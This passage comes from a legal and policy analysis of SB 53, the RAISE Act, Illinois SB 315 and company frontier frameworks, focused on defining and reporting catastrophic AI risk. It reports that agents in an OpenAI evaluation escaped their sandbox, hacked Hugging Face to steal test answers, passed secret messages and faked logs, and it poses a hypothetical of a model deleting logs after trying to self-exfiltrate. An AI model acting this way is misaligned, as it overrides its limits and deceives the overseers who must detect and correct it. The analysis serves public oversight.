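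The due-care finding, (p), may be more useful outside the Act. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so a person injured by an AI-assisted attack could sue for negligence and cite the finding as evidence that the legislature expected developers to be careful. A court would not have to give the finding much weight.

### Must a developer report an unforeseeable disaster?

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

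| Kind of incident | Harm required | Depends on the definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm that results from it | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | Yes; the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

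Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, so a disaster that nobody could have foreseen does not count as one materializing. The developer must still report the disaster if it involved a loss of control and injured even one person, regardless of foreseeability or the 50-person threshold.

The gap appears when nobody is hurt or the model stays under control. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $3 billion worth of data without injuring anyone, through a chain of events no reasonable developer would have predicted. The loss-of-control category does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report the event only if the risk had been foreseeable and material, or if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

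Few developers could confidently rely on this gap. Courts would probably ask whether the general kind of disaster was foreseeable, and almost any disaster looks predictable in hindsight. A developer might argue more successfully that the risk had seemed too unlikely to be material. Either argument would look bad after a $3 billion loss, and filing a short report would cost much less than defending either one.

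It is also unclear whether the second category covers an attack that could have killed thousands but killed ten. Arnold and Llerena appear to read the category as requiring more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A court might accept less, because the statute refers only to "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk's materialization. But if there are only ten casualties, it is not obvious that a risk of more than 50 has materialized.

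A developer must warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception is the only one of the four categories of incident that doesn't require harm to have already occurred, so this rule mostly helps to prevent further injuries.

### The Hugging Face incident

The first public incident to test the deception category happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated computing environment. Agents built on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to OpenAI's evaluation.

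No one was injured, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena found each of its elements uncertain. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but the public evidence at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests arguably did not apply. The hardest element to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the financial damage was limited and stealing test answers is far less serious than a billion-dollar catastrophe.

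Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services was firmer, saying at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, an investigation by the research group Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

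Faked logs are fairly good evidence of deception against the developer. An unsupervised cyberattack by a large group of cooperating agents also resembles one kind of conduct in the definition. The case for mandatory reporting was therefore stronger in September than on August 10, although a court could still reasonably decide that the catastrophic-risk element was missing. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

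Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. A reporting rule is supposed to start that investigation. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without injuries, and of unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities. Even when SB 53 applies, the report form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

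### How the wording changed in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments in February and March. The early bill had no general transparency duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March version as a plan for a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers who reported "critical risks". TechCrunch's *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* puts the threshold for a critical risk at more than 100 people dead or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

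In June, a group of experts published a report on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The later exclusion for public information follows the same reasoning. The group also recalled how tobacco companies had hidden their own research on cancer, and argued that AI companies should disclose their internal findings.

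Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced a broader bill on July 9 that drew on the report. By then the bill's term was "catastrophic risk", defined as a "foreseeable and material risk". A floor analysis of the September text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still uses the older term, "critical risk", in its summary of the whistleblower rules, but the enacted law does not use it.

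The July wording in the table comes from an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated July 16.

| Subject | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct or assist in one | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
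| Stolen weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable after death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Framework | Describes testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters |
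| Internal-use assessments | Public | Confidential summary to the state |

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 widened the law, but nearly every other change in the table narrowed it. According to the committee's September analysis, the legislature made the late changes "to address opposition concerns". The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Hugging Face incident would have been easier to classify under the July wording, because OpenAI would not have had to ask whether the incident showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

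### The separate test for whistleblowers

SB 53 also adds a definition of catastrophic risk to the state's Labor Code, which applies to employees who report dangers. This second definition uses the same risk phrase and thresholds but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". If a frontier developer also makes a smaller general-purpose model, trained with 10^25 operations, the developer's framework need not cover that model, but an employee can still have protection for reporting a catastrophic risk from it.

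To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The July bill protected a report that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk", without this further requirement. Under the enacted wording, an engineer who has seen a model produce a workable nerve-agent recipe has a strong claim to protection. An engineer who has noticed a worrying rise in the model's general chemistry scores may have found a foreseeable and material risk, but would have difficulty arguing that the danger is specific.

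A whistleblower must have reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which employees can use if they have a good-faith belief.

Business groups told the legislature that the "specific and substantial danger" test was too subjective because researchers often disagree about what is risky. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* objects that late amendments restricted both what people may report and who may report it. The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and thousands of other staff.

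That criticism is fair, but the excluded employees still have some protection. Anyone with special protection can report a violation of SB 53 without proving any danger, and California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report legal violations. The governor's experts worried, for example, about a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy. A large frontier developer that breaks its published framework now breaks the law, so employees who report it are protected. SB 53 does not protect most staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

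### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53 defend its modest demands as a response to uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use when writing later laws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill and argued that without it, competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs.

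This is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to keep reporting narrow. If the law is meant to produce evidence, the state should hear about events like an AI system's unexpected escape from a test. Californians learned about the Hugging Face incident because the companies chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

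Business groups argued that the $500 million revenue threshold ignores small companies with dangerous models, and quoted the governor's experts, who had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it is not required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

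By August 2026, OpenAI wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). The next month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State standards could prevent two developers from applying different thresholds to the same dangerous capability, as in the pathogen example. For now, these are only recommendations, and each large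 developer still sets its own thresholds.

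## What did New York and Illinois change in California's wording?

New York started with its own wording in the first RAISE bill, which its legislature passed in June 2025, about a month before Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency law. The RAISE bill would have kept some AI models off the market. In 2026 the legislature adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk instead, but kept or added a few provisions of its own. Illinois took the same definition and added a yearly audit.

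### The June 2025 bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered "critical harm", which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, if a large developer's model caused or "materially enabled" it. The harm also had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if done by a person, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

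The June bill would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Suppose a developer's tests showed a 1-in-100 chance that its model would help someone release a nerve agent and kill 100 people. The developer would almost certainly have had to hold the model back until it had reduced the risk. Under SB 53, it must publish a summary of the result and do whatever it committed to in its own framework.

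The June bill also went further than SB 53 in specifying what developers had to look for. Each developer needed a written "safety and security protocol" with a detailed testing procedure. The tests had to cover whether the model could evade control and whether someone could misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure.

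Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the current law's framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk than the old protocol did. This fairly describes the current law's headings, but the June bill set questions that the tests had to answer, while the current law leaves developers to write their own.

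The June bill used foreseeability mainly to limit a developer's responsibility for what other people did. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or mitigated the harm. "Probable" is stricter than the ordinary test in *Bigbee*, the telephone booth case. A developer could have argued that a chemist's use of its model to make a nerve agent was foreseeable but not probable. The current law has no such condition, so in this respect it covers more.

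### The governor's bargain

Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. In her signing memo, Governor Kathy Hochul similarly criticized the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

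Hochul signed the June bill anyway on December 19, 2025, on the condition, according to Davis Polk, that the legislature pass amendments the two sides had already agreed on. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) calls the result the final version. The June bill was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law, so the deployment ban may formally have been in force for the eight days before she signed the amendments. They postponed the Act's effective date to January 1, 2027, and repeal the ban on that same date.

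The change began with a complaint about specificity, but "foreseeable" and "material" are no more exact than "unreasonable", and the legislature defined none of the three. The more important change is in the consequence of misjudging a risk. A developer that misjudged an "unreasonable" risk would have released a model illegally, while one that misjudges a "material" risk may leave something out of its assessments.

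The amendment also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50, shortened the list of crimes, made loss of control a separate category and required all the harm to come from a single incident. The earlier example of a model that defrauds 200,000 people would have fitted the June bill more easily because it had no single-incident rule. Some later summaries still give the old figures. For example, Levi and colleagues, writing about Illinois in July 2026, put New York's threshold at 100 people.

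### Where New York and California still differ

New York's framework duties are close to California's, but the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from SB 53 in several places that affect how a developer identifies or reports risks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the two states' framework duties as identical.

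| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did |
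| Rulemaking | No broad power | A new state office may adopt rules "as needed" |
| Responsibility of others | No clause | The developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible |

The New York legislature copied most of SB 53's framework section nearly word for word, so a court may well assume that it changed "approaches" to "handles" for a reason. In California, a developer can arguably comply by writing that it does not use outside evaluators. That statement would be a weak response to New York's requirement to describe in detail how the developer handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks. The developer might argue that it handles this by doing all the testing itself, but it would then have to explain how.

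New York's wording still doesn't specify which tests developers should run or how strict their thresholds should be. In the earlier pathogen example, a developer could keep its threshold at three steps out of five. But it would have to explain how it counts a step and how it measures the model's help with each one, so outside experts could at least criticize those methods.

New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the event that starts it may matter more. In New York, the deadline starts to run when a developer learns facts from which a reasonable person would believe that an incident occurred, even if the developer has not concluded that one did.

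Suppose an engineer finds at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a model has deleted part of its own activity log after trying to copy itself out of the company's network. She assumes it is a software bug and files a routine ticket. Two weeks later, the security team works out what happened. If Monday's facts supported a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, the New York report was due by 9 a.m. on Thursday of that first week. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the security team finished, and that its 15-day deadline ran from then. Illinois uses the New York deadline and the same "reasonable belief" test.

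This partly answers Arnold and Llerena's objection that a developer often can't classify an incident until someone has investigated it. But the known facts must support every element of the definition, including "materially increased catastrophic risk" in cases of deception. The June bill would have been easier to apply. It required developers to report a model that acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even without deception or injury. That test fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than any of the four categories New York later took from California.

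The clause on other people's responsibility survives from the June bill, but it probably adds little. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital network whose managers had ignored a security update for two years, the developer could blame the criminals and the hospital, and argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to the damage. A California developer could make the same argument without such a clause, because the definition there also requires a material contribution. Most violations also don't depend on who caused the harm. A developer that skipped a promised test, or failed to report a qualifying incident on time, has broken the law even if the hospital was mostly to blame.

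Morrison Foerster also points out that the RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections. Such protections matter for risk identification because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company overlooked a danger. In September 2026 the attorney general's office publicized an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the portal does not protect them from being fired.

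### Could New York define "foreseeable" and "material"?

The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers note that SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. They expect the department to be active because it has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade.

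DIGIT could try to define "material" with a number, for example by treating a covered catastrophe as a material risk if its yearly probability is at least 1 in 10,000. But two careful teams could study the same model and estimate that probability at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. Only the first team would find a material risk to assess, so a developer would have a reason to prefer the second.

A rule based on test results would be easier to check. DIGIT might presume that a risk is material if a model helps biology graduates complete a named set of laboratory tasks much faster than they could with a search engine. But the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a developer could object, with some justification, that DIGIT had taken over a decision the legislature left to companies.

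The simplest rule for "foreseeable" would be a list of dangers that every developer must treat as foreseeable, which DIGIT could update after each serious incident. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, DIGIT could add the escape of AI agents from a test environment through an unknown software flaw. Companies might not look for risks beyond the list, so the rule would need to say that other risks can be foreseeable too.

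DIGIT might achieve more by collecting information than by writing definitions. The Act allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks and to provide further information after an incident. If nine of ten submitted frameworks described tests for a particular danger, that would be good evidence that a reasonable developer would have anticipated it.

Rules can fill gaps in a statute but cannot rewrite it, so DIGIT could not bring back the deployment ban or treat an incident with 20 deaths and little property damage as a catastrophe. Its rules would not bind courts in California or Illinois, although a judge there might find them persuasive. They could still affect companies in those states. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers operate in all three states, and few companies would want to keep separate lists of foreseeable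 risks for New York and California.

So far, DIGIT has done little that bears on either word. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21 that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would become DIGIT's deputy director and oversee the Act's introduction. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

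The Act requires registrants to give their names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and to renew the filing every two years. None of this information concerns the risks of their models. As of early December 2026, DIGIT does not appear to have issued any rules or guidance on what "foreseeable" or "material" means. Its first annual report, due in 2028, may recommend changes to the Act.

### What can an Illinois auditor check?

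Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They told the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance, which normally carries less legal weight than rules.

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the auditor must be free of certain conflicts of interest.

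The audit report states whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explains any deviations. It also assesses the developer's internal controls, the procedures for making sure its staff follow the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

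Two law firms describe the auditor's task differently. Akerman expects auditors to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols, while Cooley expects them to evaluate a company's judgments about catastrophic risk and verify that its safeguards work. Akerman's description seems closer to the law when a developer has missed a risk, because an auditor compares the company's conduct with its obligations under the Act, and Illinois, like California, does not appear to have imposed a general obligation to find every foreseeable risk.

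Suppose a developer's framework promises to test before each release whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer runs the test only in English, and the model refuses. The developer's transparency report lists 40 supported languages, and in several of them the model gives the instructions. A reasonable developer would probably have anticipated that. If the framework promised tests in every supported language, the auditor should report a deviation. If it promised only to test the model, the developer kept its promise, and the auditor would have difficulty calling the English-only test a violation.

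An auditor could still catch some missed risks indirectly. If a framework omitted chemical weapons, she could report that it did not meet the Act's requirements. If the developer claimed to follow an industry standard that calls for testing in many languages, she could compare its tests with that standard. And if an engineer had reported the problem months earlier and nobody had acted, she could report a failure of internal controls, although the developer would then have mishandled a known risk rather than overlooked a foreseeable one.

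All of these routes except the first depend on something the company has promised or written down, so a developer that wants an easy audit has a reason to promise little. New York's wording makes that harder, because most developers will probably write one framework for all three states, and it will have to describe matters "in detail" to satisfy New York. The Illinois auditor will then have more specific promises to check.

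The audit may also change what a company knows, because once an auditor mentions the untested languages, even in passing, the developer can no longer claim it was unaware of the danger. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the process. That advice is sensible for a client, but the public will learn less from the reports if companies and their lawyers push auditors to put less in writing.

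Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected before the bill became law that nobody, in Illinois or elsewhere, has the infrastructure for credible audits of this kind. The objection is strongest where an auditor would have to decide which dangers a developer should have foreseen, because experts disagree about that and have no settled standard. It is weaker for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, which resembles work auditors already do in finance and cybersecurity. Auditors also have until the requirement starts in 2028 to prepare.

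A New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would close the gap more directly. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced it at the end of October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years and require them to report, within 72 hours, a significant increase in a model's risk. If an examiner's job is to judge the risk assessment itself, she could report the untested languages even if the framework didn't mention them.

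## How have AI companies applied the definition in their published frameworks?

SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework since January 1, 2026. Anthropic released its framework on December 19, 2025, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic calls it the Frontier Compliance Framework and uses it for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

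Both companies also kept older, voluntary safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce under SB 53, but the boundary between the voluntary policies and the compliance documents isn't always clear. OpenAI's compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases, so a court might have to decide whether the appendix is part of that document.

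It is less certain which documents Google and Meta rely on. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to SB 53 only through a footnote link to Anthropic's announcement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, doesn't appear to name the law, although its whistleblower procedure uses the statutory phrase "specific and substantial danger".

xAI has moved away from the statute's wording. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that it complied with SB 53 and quoted the main part of the definition of catastrophic risk, though not the exclusions. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) did neither.

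### The five frameworks compared

In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The entries for Anthropic come from its published summaries of its framework.

| Company | Repeats the statutory definition? | Risk categories | Added or left out, compared with SB 53 | Threshold | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not in its summaries | CBRN; cyberattacks; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Adds manipulation | Tiers of capability | Not in its summaries |
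| OpenAI | In a close paraphrase | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Adds manipulation | Three tiers of capability for each category except manipulation | "In some cases", for models that get around oversight |
| Google DeepMind | No | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Adds manipulation and the acceleration of AI research | "Critical" and lower "tracked" capability levels | High-risk uses, for AI research and misalignment only |
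| Meta | No | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Adds large-scale fraud directed by people; leaves radiological and nuclear weapons for further study | The model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario; some test scores | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" |
| xAI, June 2026 | No | CBRN; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Adds manipulation | "Acceptable" risk, without numbers | No separate provision |

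Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale, for instance to interfere in an election. SB 53 doesn't mention it. xAI attributes the term to the European code, and the code is probably why OpenAI covers harmful manipulation too.

The legal categories seem to have led at least one company to cover more risks. Anthropic says the thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Its compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which SB 53 names.

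The widest differences concern internal use. OpenAI applies its process to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal risks from models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 mentions such circumvention only as one example of internal risk. OpenAI's wording would probably cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, because they escaped their restrictions, but it would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to plan a poisoning.

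Google DeepMind addresses that second danger. It concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough to control misuse by insiders, so it requires no further safeguards for now. A reader may doubt the conclusion, but Google has at least described its approach, as SB 53 requires. xAI's position is weaker. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised to review risks such as "oversight evasion" before a wide internal rollout, and listed the share of its code written by its own models among the figures it might publish. The 2026 version contains neither, even though internal use is one of the ten matters a framework must address.

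### Does any company explain "foreseeable" or "material"?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't define either word in their frameworks, and Anthropic doesn't in its summaries. Their thresholds give some indication of how they understand the two ideas.

OpenAI's framework comes closest to the statute's definition. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and gives the example of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The example leaves out serious injuries, so a chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people but killed nobody would not meet it. The omission is probably harmless, because OpenAI also says that its "systemic" risks include every catastrophic risk under SB 53.

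OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm when it decides whether to accept a risk. This resembles the balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson*, the securities case about secret merger talks. But OpenAI doesn't publish a probability above which a risk becomes unacceptable, and it calls the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment".

Google DeepMind sets its critical capability levels by analyzing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. The word "main" adds a condition beyond foreseeability. Suppose Google's experts can foresee eight ways a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and they base the threshold on the three most likely. The other five are still foreseeable. Google could defend leaving them out if they are too improbable to be material, or if a model would need the same abilities for all eight.

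Under Meta's 2026 wording, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a "material factor" in it, but "material" is undefined. This wording is still closer to SB 53's "materially contribute" than Meta's 2025 test, which required a model to "uniquely enable" a threat. Two rival models that could each guide a novice through making a nerve agent could both be material factors, even though neither would uniquely enable the threat.

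Several companies measure a model's contribution against a world without modern AI. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline "without generative AI", and Meta asks whether someone could cause the same harm without general-purpose AI. All three baselines fit SB 53's exclusion for information available from sources other than a foundation model.

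Google also considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company already offers a similarly capable model with weak safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little danger. That comparison can't remove a risk from SB 53's definition, but the Act doesn't forbid the release.

xAI's 2025 framework applied extra safeguards to requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of mass violence or similar harm. That is the apparently lower standard from the separate Illinois bill mentioned earlier. xAI dropped it in 2026 in favor of a test based on whether the user's request shows an intent to develop or use such weapons. A careful terrorist who hides that intent might be easier to catch under the old wording.

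### Which risks are too speculative to track?

Meta gives the most explicit answer. A risk must meet four criteria to be included in its framework:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the harm and simulate at least one scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** Nobody could cause it in the same way with existing tools other than general-purpose AI.
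- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the effects immediately, or nobody could feasibly reverse them.

Requiring a simulation is a practical rule for engineers, but it is narrower than legal foreseeability because a reasonable developer can anticipate a danger before anyone has invented a good test for it. The last criterion could also exclude a harm that SB 53 covers. If a terrorist used a model's advice to release a chemical weapon into a reservoir, the weapon might slowly injure 60 people whom doctors could treat. That could be a single incident under the Act even though the harm was neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Meta says its other safety processes handle serious harms that don't meet its criteria, but those processes are outside the framework.

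Meta lists radiological and nuclear weapons as "emerging" risks and doesn't set thresholds for them. It reasons that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the materials, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI also cites the difficulty of obtaining materials and adds that researchers can't fully study the subject without classified information, but it keeps both types of weapon in its main category.

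Meta would find it hard to argue that these weapons are unforeseeable, because the statute names them and the other four companies list them. It could better argue that its models currently add no material risk. That argument depends on an assessment of the models, so publishing one would strengthen it. In its 2025 framework, xAI reported that assessments so far had found no substantial increase in the likelihood of nuclear or radiological misuse.

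Companies have the most difficulty applying the definition to loss of control. xAI calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and instead measures tendencies that might make them worse, such as deception. Meta writes that many of the possible harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it tests for failures in its ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in operation.

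This is a sensible way to prepare for a disaster whose details nobody can predict, and it doesn't imply that the danger is unforeseeable. Meta assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if humans permanently lost control of a powerful system. In the terms of *Derdiarian*, the case about the roadworks crash, Meta foresees the general kind of harm but not how it will happen.

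However, Meta left a model's escape from containment on its list of emerging risks. In July 2026, three months after the date on Meta's framework, the agents in OpenAI's test escaped their isolated environment. That incident makes it harder for a developer to call such an escape too speculative to plan for.

### From threshold to report: cyberattacks at Meta

Meta's framework shows in some detail how a company can turn a legal category into a test. For cyberattacks, Meta begins with outcomes it wants to prevent, including an attack that AI makes much cheaper or easier and that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta doesn't quantify either phrase, so a $100 million attack might count even though SB 53's threshold is above $1 billion.

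The first test is a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Meta lets the model try each puzzle ten times and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt works. A model that scores below 75% in every puzzle category receives a "moderate or lower" risk rating and needs no further cyberattack testing at that stage.

Because the model gets ten attempts, it can reach 75% without being very reliable. If it has a 13% chance of solving any puzzle on each independent attempt, its expected score is:

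1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

The test is therefore fairly cautious. A model that fails 87% of the time can still trigger the next stage.

A model that reaches 75% in any category receives a provisional "high" rating, and Meta doesn't deploy it until it has completed harder tests. These include breaking into a simulated corporate network with several machines and standard defenses. Meta says the "high" rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model completed one such attack without setting off an alarm or produced a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software.

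The second stage is somewhat ambiguous. Meta says it bases the "high" rating on "reliable and consistent success", but its network example appears to require only one success in ten attempts. If a model succeeded once in ten attempts, a release team could cite the general standard to argue against a "high" rating, while a regulator could cite the example to argue for one.

In April 2026, Meta changed its prescribed response to a "high" rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which requires it to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment. The update also made the "high" threshold easier to reach by replacing the phrase "uniquely enable".

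Finally, Meta must publish a "preparedness report" with its evaluation results, its safeguards, its reasons for releasing the model and, where available, a comparison with human experts. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced one for the model Muse Spark on April 8, the day after the framework's date. To check such a report against the framework, a reader needs a score for each category of puzzle. An average of 60% would look safely below the threshold even if the score in one category were 80%.

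### Why published numbers matter

Meta and xAI have both published numerical limits for requests about biological weapons. Meta's example requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. In 2025, xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For 1,000 questions, the limits work out as follows:

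| Limit | Unsafe or restricted answers allowed |
|---|---|
| Meta, ordinary questions | Up to 200 |
| Meta, under attack | Up to 600 |
| xAI in 2025 | Fewer than 50 |

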